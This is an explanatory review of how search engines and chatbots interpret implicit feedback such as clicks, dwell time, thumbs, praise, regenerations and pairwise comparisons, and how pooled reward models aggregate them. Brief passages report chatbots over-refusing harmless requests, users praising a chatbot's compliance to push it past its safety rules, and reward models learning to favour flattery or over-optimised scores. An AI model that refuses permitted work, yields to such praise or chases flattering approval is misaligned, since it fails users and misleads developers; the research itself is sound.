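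But fewer clicks can also be a bad sign. In the eye-tracking experiment, students clicked less when reversing the order of the results made the page worse. A search engine needs other evidence to tell good abandonment from bad. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) used reading times and touch gestures on phones to classify abandoned searches, and was correct 75% of the time. These signals make a missing click less ambiguous, but they don't fully resolve what it means.

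### A missing click from different people

Even when the page doesn't contain the answer, an unclicked result is stronger evidence from some people than from others. Under the position-based model, somebody may leave a result unclicked because they never examined it, or because they did and it failed to attract them. Write w for the probability that the person examines that rank and θ for the current estimate of attractiveness. After no click, the probability that the result would have attracted this person is

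(1 − w)θ / (1 − wθ).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the result was attractive but the person never saw it, and the bottom is the total probability of no click. The expectation-maximisation algorithm applies this formula to every unclicked result. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro, 2026) uses it for the sideways-scrolling rows of items on streaming services and in online shops.

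Suppose a result in the lower half of the page has an estimated attractiveness of 0.3. One user reads thoroughly and examines that rank in 60% of searches. If she doesn't click, the estimate for her falls to 0.15. Another user rarely looks beyond the first few results and examines that rank in 10% of searches. If he doesn't click, the estimate for him falls only to 0.28, because he probably never saw the result.

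A model that uses the average examination rate, 35%, for both users would lower the estimate to 0.22 in either case. That drop is too small when the thorough reader doesn't click and too large when the other user doesn't. A click means the same thing from both users, who differ only in how far down the page they read.

### Differences between searchers

Display time, or dwell time, is the time a person spends on a page after clicking. Search engines have long used it to sort good clicks from bad ones, often with the 30-second threshold mentioned earlier. Joachims and colleagues cite research in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them, but the relationship was much less reliable in search.

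Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, followed seven people's online searching for fourteen weeks. Software recorded which pages they viewed and for how long. The participants said what tasks they were working on, assigned the pages to those tasks, and rated how useful each page was. Kelly and Belkin found no general relationship between display time and usefulness, but display times differed significantly between tasks and between people.

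A single threshold can fail when people read at different speeds. Suppose a fast reader spends 20 seconds on useful pages and 5 seconds on useless ones, while a slow reader spends 60 seconds and 35 seconds. The 30-second rule would count all of the fast reader's visits as failures and all of the slow reader's as successes. In this example, the engine could separate useful pages from useless ones perfectly if it compared each visit with the same reader's other visits.

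This suggests setting a separate threshold for each person. White and Kelly (2006) tested the idea in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance*, using logs from a long-term study of everyday searching. They compared four versions of an algorithm that treats a page as relevant if the person displayed it for longer than a threshold, which was tailored to the task, the user, both or neither. Tailoring to the task improved performance, but tailoring to the user made it worse.

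One possible explanation is that each person's threshold was an average over very different tasks, which causes the same problem as averaging one listener's skips across situations. That would also match the Pinterest finding that the current visit reveals much more about a person's purpose than their history does. Personal differences may still matter. Kelly and Belkin found them, and a system might benefit from adjusting for the person once it has accounted for the task.

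In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-Level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) found that the dwell time that indicates satisfaction also depends on a page's topic, length and reading difficulty. Forty seconds may be long enough to read a recipe but not a legal judgment. They estimated separate distributions of dwell time for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks on different kinds of page, and predicted satisfaction better with them than with simpler uses of dwell time. Like a feedback habit, these distributions describe the same behaviour under satisfaction and dissatisfaction, but for kinds of page rather than individual users.

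### When logs cannot separate position from relevance

All of these corrections depend on estimating things that nobody observes, and sometimes the logs do not contain enough information to do so. In the earlier example, one result (A) gets 18% of clicks at rank 1 and another (B) gets 9% at rank 5. If the search engine has always shown them in those places, at least two explanations fit the clicks perfectly.

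| | Rank 1 examined | Rank 5 examined | Attractiveness of A | Attractiveness of B | Clicks on B if moved to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 90% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 27% |
| Second explanation | 90% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 13.5% |

B is the better result in the first explanation, and A is in the second. A billion more searches with the same ranking would not show which is right, because both explanations predict the same clicks. Attractiveness is therefore not identifiable from these logs. Showing B at rank 1 a few thousand times would distinguish the two explanations, since they predict very different click rates there.

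*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an engine can't always recover relevance from its logs. Whether it can depends on a network with a point for each rank, in which two ranks are linked if the engine has shown the same result for the same query at both. If all the ranks are connected, directly or through other ranks, the engine can work out how much attention each rank gets relative to the others. If the network splits into separate pieces, the engine can't compare results in one piece with results in another.

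Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, extended this analysis to two-tower models, which companies such as Airbnb and Yandex have used for search. A two-tower model has two neural networks. One estimates relevance from features of the query and result, such as how many words they share. The other estimates the effect of the result's rank, and sometimes of the device or page layout. During training, the model adds the two outputs and converts the sum into the probability of a click. After training, the search engine ranks results using only the first network.

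Hager and colleagues proved that it can be enough for such a model to see similar results at different ranks, rather than the same result, provided that the relevance network gives similar results similar scores. In simulations with a million search sessions and a ranking that never changed, a model that learned a separate relevance for each result failed, while models that used features recovered the correct position effects.

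That success depended on the simulated users behaving exactly as the model assumed. The researchers then created a mismatch, for example by hiding 36 of the 136 features that the original ranking had used. This made the estimates of position bias wrong, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. Weighting rare placements more heavily removed the extra error, but only if the ranking varied at least a little. It did not correct the mismatch itself.

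Developers therefore face a trade-off. More features help a model match real behaviour but make it less likely that any two results are alike, and the proof requires some that are. Adding explanations for bias creates a similar problem. Hager and colleagues give the example of five ranks, three types of content and two types of device, which make 30 combinations that the logs have to connect. If the model also gave each of 1,000 users a separate examination rate for every combination, it would have 30,000 rates to estimate. Most users do not search enough to supply the data, and a person's feedback habit would be even harder to estimate because it also describes what their clicks mean.

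As a search engine improves, its logs may become less informative. In Ma's model, a more accurate ranking gives people more reason to trust the top result and stop there, so the engine gets less information about the results below it. It may then never correct the position of a result that should rank higher.

A model can also predict clicks accurately but explain them wrongly, as both rows of the table above show. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues compared click models for carousels with eye-tracking data and found that a model can fit clicks well and still give an unrealistic picture of what people looked at. The model trained on both eye movements and clicks matched actual viewing most closely and predicted clicks best, but most services don't have eye-tracking data from their users.

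Standard methods also don't show when the data are inadequate, because they return a single number for each quantity even when many others would fit. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, instead train a model to return a range of plausible values for how attractive each result is and how likely users are to examine each rank. They acknowledge that, in theory, the training method can shrink every range to a single point, so the ranges are only a rough guide to uncertainty.

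Hager's thesis tested six established corrections for position bias on the largest public collection of real search clicks, from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The data contained clear evidence of position bias, and correcting for it reliably improved predictions of clicks, but it did not consistently bring rankings closer to experts' judgements. Ma used Baidu's data to train models on how far down the page people had read, and their rankings were closer to the experts' than those of comparable models trained on clicks.

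### The purpose of a click

Position bias arises from exposure, or which results a person had the chance to choose. The position-based and cascade models correct for exposure and then treat a click as a sign that the result was relevant, without accounting for what the person was trying to do.

*User Intent, Behaviour, and Perceived Satisfaction in Product Search* (2018) combined an online survey, a user study and search logs from a large commercial site, and sorted shoppers' searches into three kinds by purpose. In target finding, shoppers know which product they want. In decision making, they are choosing between candidates, and in exploration they are looking around. Behaviour and satisfaction differed between the three, and the researchers predicted satisfaction particularly well for target finding and decision making. A shopper choosing between two kettles may click on one only to confirm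 that it's too small, while the same click from someone who came for that kettle is probably the start of a purchase.

Some click models account for differences between users or searches. *Personalized Click Model through Collaborative Filtering* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2012) lets the attractiveness of a result depend on who is searching. Few people issue the same query often enough to be modelled alone, so the model also uses data from users with similar clicks. It predicted clicks better than models that treat all users alike. It can learn that a programmer who searches for "python" wants the language and a zookeeper wants the snake, but it interprets both users' clicks the same way, as a sign that the result attracted them.

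Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2011) allowed for differences between searches in *Characterizing Search Intent Diversity into Click Models*. They argued that people with different needs may type the same query, so a result can be relevant to the words and still not be what this person wants. Their model therefore multiplies relevance by a further number between 0 and 1 for each search session, which reflects how well the query expresses the person's need:

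P(click | examined) = session term × relevance.

Mathematically, the new term works like a second examination probability. When its value is low for a session, a missing click is weaker evidence that a result is irrelevant, because the person would probably have passed over a relevant result too. But a click is equally strong evidence of relevance whatever the session's value.

A third approach is to weight clicks by how noisy they are. *A Noise-aware Click Model for Web Search* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2012) estimates the noise in each click and gives noisier clicks less weight. This method can discount a careless click almost entirely, but it can't treat a click as evidence against the result.

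Suppose two people click on the same page of dubious health claims. One believes the claims and wants to read more, and the other is a doctor who wants to see what her patients have been reading. If the page is ranked first and both stop searching afterwards, the dynamic Bayesian network counts both as satisfied, which is right in the sense that both found what they were looking for. But an engine that used their clicks to choose health advice for each of them would misjudge what to recommend to the doctor, and correcting for rank would not reveal the mistake.

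## What do thumbs, praise and regenerations mean to people using a chatbot?

A search engine shows a list of results, so its developers can learn from which ones people choose and which they skip. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so developers look instead at what the user does next, such as pressing a thumbs-up, thanking the chatbot, complaining or asking for another answer. Research on these reactions is much newer than research on clicks. Most of it comes from companies studying their own products, or from academics working with a few public collections of conversations.

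### Who gives feedback

Very few answers get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use, with a sample of 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. These developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations.

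People's own accounts are quite different. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. More than half of those said they did so at least half of the times they used ChatGPT. But the researchers were looking for people who gave feedback, and recruited some of them on AI forums, so the survey can't show how common feedback is among users in general. Someone who rates only one of 30 answers in a session could also truthfully say they gave feedback that time.

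In the survey, daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have pressed a thumb, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. People who pressed thumbs also tended to rate regenerated answers. This was the strongest association, at 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it suggests that some people are more willing than others to give feedback of any kind. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, so other groups may behave differently.

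Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 78 people why they had given no feedback. The most common reason, given by 27, was that they didn't know they could. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with 16 chatbot users. The five who had little experience with complex tasks hadn't realised they could give feedback, or said the chatbot had never asked for it. For someone who doesn't know that a button exists, both probabilities in the feedback habit are zero, so a missing thumb is not evidence either way.

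People react more often in words than with buttons. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' messages and found negative wording in about 7% of turns and positive wording in about 1%. They suggest this is because a complaint can lead to a better answer, whereas praise often isn't needed. Silence after a good answer is therefore normal. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) likewise notes that people who get the answer they want may just leave, like satisfied searchers who click on nothing.

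But people also leave quietly after a bad answer. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed would abandon a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Several others started a new conversation or tried a different chatbot. The log of the first conversation ends as it would if the user had been happy.

### When people press thumbs-up

The most detailed account of when people give thumbs comes from Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The team trained separate models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would give a message a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the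 team's main reward model, which had learned from comparisons of answers made by trained annotators. But the team decided that neither prediction was safe to use as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to an early clarifying question. Suppose someone wants help planning a holiday, and the character first asks about their budget. That question may be why the plan is good, but only the plan gets a thumbs-up. The model predicting thumbs therefore learned to favour long answers over questions.

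Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people and characters thank each other and say good night. They might be rating the whole conversation or just saying goodbye, but the training data attach the thumbs-up to the last message. A model can then learn that pleasantries and flattery earn approval.

The other two problems concern what a model can learn from such data. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly by activity, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone. The models also gave too much weight to the mood earlier in the conversation. If a user has been delighted for the last ten messages, a thumbs-up is likely even if the latest answer is mediocre.

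Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of these patterns and don't report whether users differed. The patterns depend on the activity or the point in the conversation, and could all arise even if everybody used the thumbs-up in the same way.

Meta had previously used hearts as a direct reward for its Meta AI chatbot, but here it gave users' reactions a smaller role. A model wrote several candidate answers to each prompt, and the predictions of thumbs and continued conversation helped rank them. If the best candidate scored above a threshold, the next version was trained to imitate it.

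Ranking removes some of the problems. All the candidates answer the same message in the same conversation, so the activity and the earlier mood give none of them an advantage. The preferences for long answers and pleasantries remain, because candidates can differ in both. But ranking only selects among answers that a model already gives, while reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards whatever scores well.

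The team had seen this kind of over-optimisation fail with version 12. In tests on users' prompts, the main reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released the version to some users, the amount of engagement among those who used it fell by 2.9%. The reward model involved was based on annotators' judgements, so this failure isn't direct evidence against thumbs. But it made the team more cautious about optimising any learned score too hard, and Nie and colleagues give it as one reason for using reactions only in ranking.

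A thumbs-up is also limited because people usually give it before they know how things turn out. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be satisfied with code that looks plausible but contains a subtle error. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that someone who follows a chatbot's advice and later regrets it may never return to say so. If they don't, their thumbs-up stays in the data as a success.

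### Thanks and praise

Thanking a chatbot is also partly a matter of manners. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes messages such as "ok thank you!" as a way to maintain a social relationship, and finds that they often come at the end of a successful exchange. *WildFeedback* (2024), which builds training data from real conversations, treats "thank you" as a sign of satisfaction. That is reasonable if people thank chatbots more often after a success than after a failure, but thanks are weak evidence of satisfaction when they come from someone polite enough to give them either way.

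*WildFeedback* interpreted written comments using criteria that a language model had derived from conversations users had rated with a thumb. These interpretations therefore depend on the small group of people who press thumbs, and on when they press them.

Praise can also be an attempt to influence the next answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, mostly to test them. WildChat comes from a service that people used for everyday tasks, with free access in exchange for sharing their conversations.

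The researchers labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations as containing praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something that was missing. Two researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (0.70) and whether the feedback was positive or negative (0.74), but less well on the exact kind (0.60).

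Feedback was very common by this definition. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 users gave some in their second message. *WildFeedback* used an automatic method and different criteria, and found feedback in only about 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations. The gap is probably this large because the two studies counted different things. If asking for more detail counts as negative feedback, most conversations contain some, including many in which the user was content and had another question.

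Liu and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback in many more conversations. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read some of these requests and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it. In LMSYS, many such users were trying to get round the chatbot's safety rules, and praised its compliance to encourage it to go further.

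Such praise is often sincere, but it is a poor guide to training because the user is pleased with a harmful answer. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, perhaps because users were praising good answers to demanding questions. Praise could therefore be a sign of a harmful answer in one collection and of a good answer in the other.

These larger comparisons are less certain than the hand-labelled data. When Liu and colleagues checked the automatic method against their own labels, it correctly sorted messages into positive, negative and no feedback only 55% of the time, so some of the messages counted as praise were probably something else.

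### Can a model learn from complaints?

A complaint can contain more information than a thumb, since it may explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps in training. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. They gave it the complaint for one set of rewrites and only the original request for the other. They then trained two small language models on each set.

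Training on the answers informed by complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short questions, and almost identical scores in the fourth. It gave worse scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

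Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual evaluations miss the improvement. They first deliberately damaged good answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve each damaged answer, with and without feedback explaining how to fix it. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 answers that real users had complained about.

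Another model checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, a model chose the better of two revisions without being told about the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

| Answers | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
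|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Deliberately damaged | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback led to more fixes in every case. But for the larger model's answers to real complaints, the judge chose the fixed answer only about a third of the time. Otherwise it chose the answer that still had the problem or declared a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on problems that a model couldn't fix without help, which suggests that a model misses similar problems when judging and when writing. Revisions made without feedback also changed style more often than substance, and the judge seemed to favor this.

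The results for damaged answers are more reliable than those for real complaints. When people checked whether revisions had fixed the damage, their agreement with the automatic check was 0.81, on the same scale from chance to perfect. For real complaints it was 0.24. The automatic check was also given the user's complaint, so it tested whether the new answer did what the user asked, which doesn't always make the answer better.

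In another test, the feedback on some of the damaged answers indicated only that there was a problem, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. This still raised the share of fixes from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. But every answer in this test was wrong, whereas a real user may press thumbs-down on a correct answer they dislike.

Many complaints apply only to the person who made them. Before the experiment with real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each one should affect the answer for everyone asking the same question. It judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%. In the researchers' example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint shows exactly what this user wants, but a model that learned from it to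 make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most other people.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment used only complaints that applied to everyone. Liu and colleagues did not remove the personal ones, and they acknowledge that users differ in whether they want, for example, a detailed explanation or a short answer. This may partly explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions. The studies also measured different things: Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to repair the answer it is about, while Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make a model better at answering other people's questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but did not train any models.

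### Why people ask for another answer

People often regenerate an answer because they are dissatisfied with it. But they may also be curious about how much the answers vary, or want several drafts of a wedding speech to choose from. Or the chatbot may have refused a harmless request or stopped halfway through a sentence, so the user is still trying to get a full answer.

Cooper and Zafiroglu found that 63% of their respondents had given feedback after regenerating an answer. At the time, ChatGPT prompted users to rate the new answer as better, worse or the same. This rating is useful whatever the reason for regenerating, since someone who only wanted a second draft can rate the two answers the same. But neither their survey nor the other chatbot studies described above included a question about why people regenerated, so they cannot show how common each reason is.

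The interviews by Sharma and colleagues come closest to showing why people regenerate answers. Half of the 16 participants said they often repeated or reworded a prompt when a conversation went wrong, in one case "out of sheer laziness". Others said it was difficult to explain what was wrong with an answer. So retrying sometimes replaces a complaint that the user can't or won't write. But the interviewers asked about conversations that went wrong, so people who retry for fun or want several drafts had little reason to mention it. Participants were also typing new prompts, which takes more effort than pressing a regenerate button.

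Developers don't all treat retries alike. Chai Research's early labelling rule marked every regenerated response as unsatisfactory, whatever the user's reason for regenerating it. Nie and colleagues mention regeneration as a behaviour that reflects a user's experience, but don't include it in their list of five reactions they tried to predict. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which looks for training signals in conversations, has a category for repeated attempts that contain no feedback. In one of its examples, a user asks for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, and then for 20 more. The last request could mean that the ideas were still dull, or that they were good enough for the user to want more.

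Suppose a user regenerates a poem three times, reads all four versions and sends the second to a friend. Chai's rule would label the first three as failures and the fourth as acceptable, even though the user chose the second.

As with skipped songs, the meaning of a regeneration can change with the task, even for the same person. Suppose, with made-up rates, that an advertising copywriter regenerates 70% of the slogans she likes and 80% of those she doesn't, because she wants alternatives either way. When she asks about tax, she regenerates 2% of satisfactory answers and 40% of unsatisfactory ones. If half of the answers satisfy her in each case, she liked about 47% of the slogans she regenerated but was satisfied with only about 5% of the tax answers she regenerated.

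What a regeneration means also depends on the chatbot. In tests on users' prompts, Nie and colleagues found that the share of harmless requests that Meta's model refused fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. Many retries with the versions that refused most may have been attempts to get past a refusal, and there would have been fewer such retries with later versions. Refusals were already rare in the conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, at less than 3% of answers, and they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. A developer that combines logs from several versions of a model may therefore be mixing regenerations that have different causes.

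### Accepting a code suggestion

Many programming tools suggest the next few lines of code as a developer types, and the developer can accept a suggestion to insert it into the file. Companies often use the acceptance rate to measure a tool's usefulness. Nam and colleagues consider this reasonable for automatic completion but not for a chat assistant, whose users may take an idea from an answer without formally accepting anything.

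Accepting an automatic code completion can mean two things, but the log records the same action for both. One developer reads the suggestion first and accepts it only if she intends to keep it. Another accepts it so that he can read it properly in the file, run it, and change or delete what doesn't work.

Suppose that half of all suggestions are good, that the first developer accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, and that the second accepts 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A suggestion accepted by the first developer then has an 89% chance of being good, compared with 56% for the second. But the second developer accepts 80% of all suggestions and the first only 45%, so a company comparing their acceptance rates would conclude that the tool works much better for the second.

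Nam and colleagues did not measure this difference, but interviews by Sharma and colleagues show that people sometimes accept answers they consider poor. Six participants described accepting an imperfect reply and finishing the work themselves, which one found faster than continuing to prompt. A few used answers with little or no checking when they were under time pressure. The participants were mainly experienced users from technology companies and universities, and they were talking about chatbots in general, not only code suggestions.

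Checking the code later would give better evidence. If it is still there after a week, the developer probably meant to keep it, or at least found no reason to remove it. Heavy editing is harder to interpret, because the suggestion may have been wrong or a helpful first draft. Nam and colleagues propose studying how much code developers rewrite and how often they regenerate answers as possible signs of difficulty.

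### Differences between users and between tasks

There is fairly good evidence that feedback varies with the task. Meta found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed across uses of its characters. A study of ChatGPT usage, quoted by National Review, found that users rated answers higher when they asked for information or advice than when they asked the chatbot to do something. This could mean that ChatGPT is better at advice, or that people rate advice more generously. The two kinds of request may also come from different people.

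Even continuing a conversation can mean opposite things. Nie and colleagues treated another message within ten minutes as a sign that a user was enjoying the chat. In the Google logs, however, conversations with negative wording averaged about ten turns, compared with about six for those with positive wording and four for neutral ones. A developer may send another message because the code still doesn't work.

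There is less evidence about lasting differences between users. The survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu suggests that some people give more feedback than others, but doesn't show whether their reasons differ. A person's record of thumbs can be misleading, because people use chatbots for different things. Suppose that 90% of every user's thumbs in role-play are positive, compared with 60% in image generation. Someone who gives four-fifths of their thumbs in role-play and the rest in image generation will have an overall share of 84% positive, while someone with the opposite split will have 66%. The first user looks more generous, although both react in the same way to the same activity.

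Comparing users within a single activity would remove this error, but it still wouldn't show whether someone has a feedback habit. A user who gives more positive thumbs than others in role-play might be easier to please, or might have received better answers. To find out which, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly, as with likes and saves, and include the answers that received no thumb.

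## What does a model learn if it reads everyone's action the same way?

A pooled model learns how often people in general take an action. If people use likes differently, the item with the most likes may satisfy fewer people than competing items do, even when every like is sincere and the records are complete.

### Frequent likers count for more

Suppose an app has equal numbers of the generous and sparing users from the earlier example. Generous users like 60% of the items that satisfy them and 30% of the rest. For sparing users, the rates are 5% and 0.5%. Two items are candidates for the top of a list that everyone sees. Item X satisfies most of the sparing users, and item Y satisfies most of the generous ones.

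Generous users like X at a rate of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

| | Sparing users satisfied | Generous users satisfied | All users satisfied | Likes from sparing users | Likes from generous users | Likes from all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item X | 90% | 30% | 60% | 4.6% | 39% | 21.8% |
| Item Y | 20% | 60% | 40% | 1.4% | 48% | 24.7% |

A model trained on both groups' likes together would rank Y above X, even though X satisfies 50% more people. Researchers could find the mistake by surveying both groups, but not from the likes alone.

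This happens because satisfaction raises the probability of a like by more in generous users than in sparing ones. Satisfying one more generous user adds 0.3 likes on average (0.60 − 0.30), while satisfying one more sparing user adds 0.045. The pooled score therefore gives a generous user's satisfaction almost seven times as much weight. A single like from a sparing user is still much better evidence of satisfaction, because the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the probabilities of a like from a satisfied and an unsatisfied user, rather than the difference.

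This error arises when a system uses the same score for everyone, as a list of popular items or a chatbot's reward model does. A feed that predicts likes separately for each user avoids it, because it compares X and Y for the same person, whose liking habits apply to both.

### Opposite habits cancel out

Some people press a heart as praise, and others press it to mark something they doubt. Suppose the two groups are equal in size. The first presses it for 40% of satisfying items and 20% of the rest, and the second for 20% of satisfying items and 40% of the rest. An item that satisfies everybody then gets hearts from 30% of viewers, and so does an item that satisfies nobody. The total therefore contains no information about quality, although each heart would be useful evidence if the model had data on which group it came from.

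If the groups also differ in taste, the pooled model can rank a divisive item above one that everybody likes. An item that satisfies everyone in the first group and no one in the second gets hearts from 40% of viewers, the highest rate possible, while an item that satisfies everyone in both groups gets hearts from 30%.

### Recognising the user or the task

A model can also predict approval accurately without learning which items are good. Developers often score such predictions by how frequently the model ranks a liked item above one without a like, as in the Pinterest study. Random guessing would score 0.5.

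If each of the generous and sparing users is satisfied by half of all items, a model that knows only each user's type would score 0.79 on this test. A model that could identify exactly which items satisfied each person, but not the person's type, would score 0.62. A developer who relied on the test would choose the first model, which is useless for deciding what to show any particular person because it ignores the items.

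*Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) describes a similar problem at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where users who never click on ads distorted the test. The engineers started calculating the score separately for each user and ad position, and averaging the results. When the score is calculated within each user, the type-only model above falls to 0.5 and the satisfaction model rises to 0.68. Researchers still use within-user scores, as in *SAILRec* (2026), a recommender based on a language model.

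Within-user scores correct for how readily people click, but not for what they mean by a click. If someone saves items they doubt so they can check them, a model gets a better score by ranking those items at the top. People who never click drop out of the calculation, because they have no clicked items to compare with unclicked ones.

Models can also use the type of task as a shortcut. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people may copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A model trained to predict copying could learn to prefer factual answers of any quality. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to refusals.

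### Hidden context and Borda count

Asking people to choose between two answers removes the difference between generous and sparing users, because every comparison produces one choice. Most reward models learn from such comparisons. But people may still choose for different reasons, and the data usually don't include those reasons.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study such hidden context, which can also include the criterion people applied, what day it was, or a lapse in judgement. They write the value of answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but a reward model has to give each answer a single score, s(a), whatever z was.

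The standard way to learn these scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(a chosen over b) = e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)).

The larger the difference between the two scores, the more often people should choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all n answers:

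BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(people choose a over b),

where the sum runs over every answer b, and a comparison of a with itself counts as a tie. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof:

1. Training has reached the best scores only when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit.
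2. The actual share is the Borda count. The predicted share depends on the answer's own score and on the scores of all the answers it could face, which are the same for every answer.
3. The predicted share rises with the answer's own score. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of answers appears equally often. It also assumes that the model can give each answer any score independently of the others. Real reward models can't do this, because they calculate all their scores from shared features of the text. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for simple models of this kind, which score each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

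Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about how people choose, training finds the model's closest approximation to the pooled choice probabilities. Pairs that people compare often get more weight. Because the target is the pooled probabilities, a better fit would not recover the separate preferences behind them.

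Borda count also makes the ranking of two answers depend on which other answers are available. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red comes first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

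How a model ranks two answers can also depend on how often other answers appear in the sample. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences change. Unlimited data would not prevent the reversal. A chatbot can therefore learn different preferences depending on which answers it happened to generate for people to compare.

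Standard training may conflict with majorities less often than these examples suggest. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that standard training follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But following the majority is not always the best way to satisfy people.

### A slight majority and a strong minority

Suppose 100 users compare two answers. Sixty slightly prefer A, with a satisfaction of 1 for A and 0.9 for B. The other 40 strongly prefer B, with a satisfaction of 0 for A and 1 for B.

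| | Satisfaction with A | Satisfaction with B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 users | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40 users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and a pooled reward model gives it the higher score. But if A were replaced with B, the 60 users who prefer A would each lose only 0.1 points, while the other 40 would each gain a full point.

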